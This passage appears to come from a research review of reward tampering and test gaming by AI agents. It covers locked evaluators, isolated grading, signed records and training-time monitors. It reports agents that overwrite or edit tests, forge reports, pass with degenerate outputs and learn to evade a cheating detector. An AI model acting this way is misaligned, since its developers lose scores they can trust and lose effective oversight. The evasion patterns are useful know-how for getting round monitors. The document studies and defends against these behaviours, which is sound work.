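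| Q-learning, rating of the action taken | 26% | 9.5 |
| Q-learning, decoupled approval | 12% | 11.9 |
| Policy gradient, rating of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Policy gradient, decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on rewards that it could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% is roughly the rate of accidents. Most of the improvement came from rating actions one step at a time. An agent trained this way tampered when a block lay on its way to the apples but didn't look for one. Separating the query from the action accounted for much of the remaining improvement. Kumar and colleagues admit that they have no principled way to distinguish active tampering from a failure to keep the feedback mechanism working.

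Penalizing tampering that a detector flags can teach an agent to evade the detector. The detector caught nearly all the tampering by an agent that had never trained against it, but the agent that did train against it learned to move both blocks a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

These results are averages over two training runs per agent. The ratings came from a neural network that had learned the task from accurate rewards, so the experiments don't show how well people would rate actions that the agent never takes.

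### Locking the evaluator

Atinafu and Cohen tested four levels of protection on agents that train machine-learning models. At the lowest, the agent could change the evaluation code and read the held-out test data during training. The other three levels locked the evaluator, blocked access to the test data, or did both. The benchmark locked the evaluator by computing the score with a clean copy of the evaluation code from outside the agent's workspace.

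A scripted attacker that tried to change the evaluation code and read the test data succeeded at both in every unprotected run. Locking the evaluator stopped the code changes from affecting the score, but the attacker could still read the test data every time. Blocking access to the data stopped the reading but not the code changes. Only the two measures together stopped both, in 120 runs with each of two small models.

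This split follows the line between tampering and gaming. Changing the evaluation code is tampering, while reading the test data is gaming because it leaves the reward process unchanged. A lock therefore works against tampering but not gaming. It doesn't matter whether we call the tampering an attack on the function or on its input, because the clean copy replaces the whole evaluation.

The agents that weren't following a script never tried to read the test data. With the evaluator locked, none of their attempts to alter the evaluation succeeded. This follows from the design, because the benchmark replaces the reported score with the trusted one. In effect, the lock turns edit A into edit F, where the agent still changes the tests but the grader uses its own copy.

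Locking increased the typical running time by about 25% to 31% with these agents, and by about 2% with a control that changed no files. Atinafu and Cohen attribute the difference to the extra evaluations and checks that run when an agent keeps changing the workspace. The experiments covered only three tasks.

### Running the code in one place and judging it in another

A clean copy of the tests isn't enough if the agent's program runs alongside them, because the program can interfere with them. *Who Grades the Agent?* therefore separates running the tests from judging the results. When the agent stops, the system collects the files the agent changed within an agreed set of folders and copies them onto a fresh version of the project. A small program runs the agent's code on each test's input and reports the output. A trusted grader, separated by a machine boundary, compares the output with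 the expected answer, which never enters the environment where the code runs.

For the shop, the grader would send the details of a 50-euro order, receive a charge and compare it with the expected value. Edits A to D would all score 0.6, because the grading uses none of the files they change. The same is true of edit G, so the mistaken test 10 would still count toward the score.

Houlamy and colleagues converted 180 of the 202 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software-engineering tasks. AI agents did most of the work, for about $10 per task. The new graders agreed with the original ones on 98.7% of 1,374 comparisons. In 12 of the 18 disagreements, the agent had changed the test files to fit its code or added tests that didn't compile, and the original grader ran whatever files the agent had left. So test edits affected the original graders' verdicts even when nobody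 had asked the agents to cheat.

The researchers also ran 429 attacks on the grading. The original graders accepted 230 of them and the new ones accepted none. That comparison flatters the new system, because rejecting these attacks was a condition for admitting a converted task. A better measure comes from a separate campaign in which Claude Opus 5.5 tried to pass without solving the tasks, and could read all the grading code but not the expected answers. The new graders rejected 126 of its 168 completed attempts. The other 42 passed for these reasons:

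- The original tests were too weak in 33 cases.
- The agent relied only on answers that were already public in 5.
- The program faked the behaviour the tests looked for in 3.
- The researchers had made a mistake in converting the task in 1.

Most of what remained was gaming. In one task, the agent had to count the tokens (the units of text a language model processes) in a dataset and write the number to a file. The test checked only that the right number appeared somewhere in the file, so a file listing every number below ten million passed, and isolation does not prevent this.

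The three faked implementations are closer to input tampering. In one, the agent's program took over the component running it and wrote the report itself. A designer can move the whole scoring rule out of the agent's reach, but the information about the agent's code has to come from running that code. So the distinction between function and input has some practical value, but it is modest because in this system a forged report passes only if it contains the right outputs.

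The regression tests, which check that existing features still work, are an exception. Some tasks have thousands of them, and 87 of the DeepSWE conversions accept their results as the original test runner reports them. An agent could forge those results, though it would still have to pass the tests for the new feature.

Everitt and Hutter don't expect isolation to keep working as agents become more capable, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences. They therefore look for designs that remove the motive to tamper. Houlamy and colleagues assume that the boundary between the two environments holds but acknowledge that it can fail. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI used a known flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, to act outside their container.

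### Records the agent can't edit

Another option is to monitor the agent. In *Truthgate*, a program outside the agent's sandbox signs a record of every command and file change, so any later alteration to the record can be detected. The record included edits that weren't visible in the finished files. In three runs, Claude Sonnet 5.5 changed the impossible check in its test file, ran the tests and then restored the file. These edits couldn't have affected the final score, so they weren't tampering, but a developer studying the model's behavior would probably want to see them.

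Simple rules applied to evidence outside the agent's reach caught only 27 of 55 cheats, all of which special-cased inputs. Another copy of Sonnet 5.5, acting as a judge, caught all 55 and wrongly flagged 5 of 202 honest passes. It did as well when it read only the agent's final report, because agents that were asked for a report always mentioned the special case. While working, Sonnet and Opus had not mentioned it in any of 52 cases. A final report is therefore an easy check, although reports might become less honest if training rewarded agents for satisfying the judge.

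If a judge's verdict is the reward, whatever the judge reads is the reward function's input, so an agent that can edit its own transcript can commit RF-input tampering. In the researchers' demonstration with scripted agents, rewriting the agent's copy of the transcript hid two commands from a simple stand-in for a judge, but the signed record kept them. Sonnet had the same opportunity in 40 runs and never edited the transcript. The signed record protects the judge's input whether the agent edited a test, changed the scoring script or gamed the task.

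*Truthgate* also tested warnings. Sonnet cheated on 22 of 60 impossible tasks without one. Telling it that an AI reviewer would read the transcript reduced this to 8. Telling it that a person would review the work reduced it to 6, as did saying only that the session was recorded. An instruction not to special-case tests reduced it to 1. Sonnet's success on solvable tasks hardly changed, and its cheating didn't shift to a tool that the researchers falsely described as unrecorded. These results concern gaming in small programming exercises. In the larger repositories of ImpossibleBench, where models often edited the tests, stricter wording made much less difference.

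### Penalising test edits during training

Locks and records do not address whether a model learns to edit its tests. One experiment used GRPO to train the small model Qwen 3 4B on programming problems with an "overwrite tests" loophole. The grader called a function containing the tests, and the model could replace it by defining a function with the same name in its answer. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. After 200 rounds, 79% of its answers passed only the model's own version of the tests, and another 14% were correct but replaced the tests anyway. Training without the loophole produced almost no such behaviour.

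The researchers tried two ways of using a monitor that flags cheating. A *penalty* lowers the reward of a flagged answer, and *screening* leaves the answer out of the training update. With a perfect monitor, the penalty reduced cheating to about zero and screening to 0.9%. Under screening, though, the model kept replacing the tests in correct answers, and cheating gradually increased again.

The monitor didn't flag those answers because it counted an answer as cheating only if the code was wrong. Under the 2021 definition, an agent tampers with the reward function if it changes the function, whatever the quality of its code, so those answers would count as tampering if the tests are part of the function. This is some evidence that the formal category identifies the behaviour worth training against, though the experiment didn't test a monitor based on that category.

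Less accurate monitors gave mixed results. When the researchers degraded the perfect monitor to 90% accuracy, cheating still averaged 15% under the penalty, mostly because of one run. A probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, was only about 80% accurate during training, but a penalty based on it prevented cheating in every run. The probe may have detected early signs of cheating that the other monitor did not flag. Probes are probably the closest current method to a reward based on the agent's beliefs, and they have the weakness that Everitt and Hutter describe, because training changes the activity they read. In runs where cheating took hold, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points. These comparisons are tentative because there were only three runs per method.

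The researchers also tried inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that the unwanted behaviour is acceptable, in the hope that the behaviour won't carry over to ordinary prompts. Some runs ended with little cheating and others with a lot.

### When the test is wrong

Locking the tests stops edit A under every model of the repository, but it also blocks edit G, so training on the shop task would keep rewarding the wrong charge of 5 euros.

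A user who wants such mistakes corrected needs a way for the agent to report them without changing the file. The small pilot in *Truthgate* suggests that asking the agent to report them helps. When the instructions asked the model to say if the tests couldn't all pass, it admitted in all 12 runs that it had not finished. When the researchers dropped that request but still prohibited changing the tests, it admitted this in only 8 of 12 runs. They also put the model under extra pressure to finish in half of these later runs, but two of the four runs in which it claimed to be done were without that pressure.
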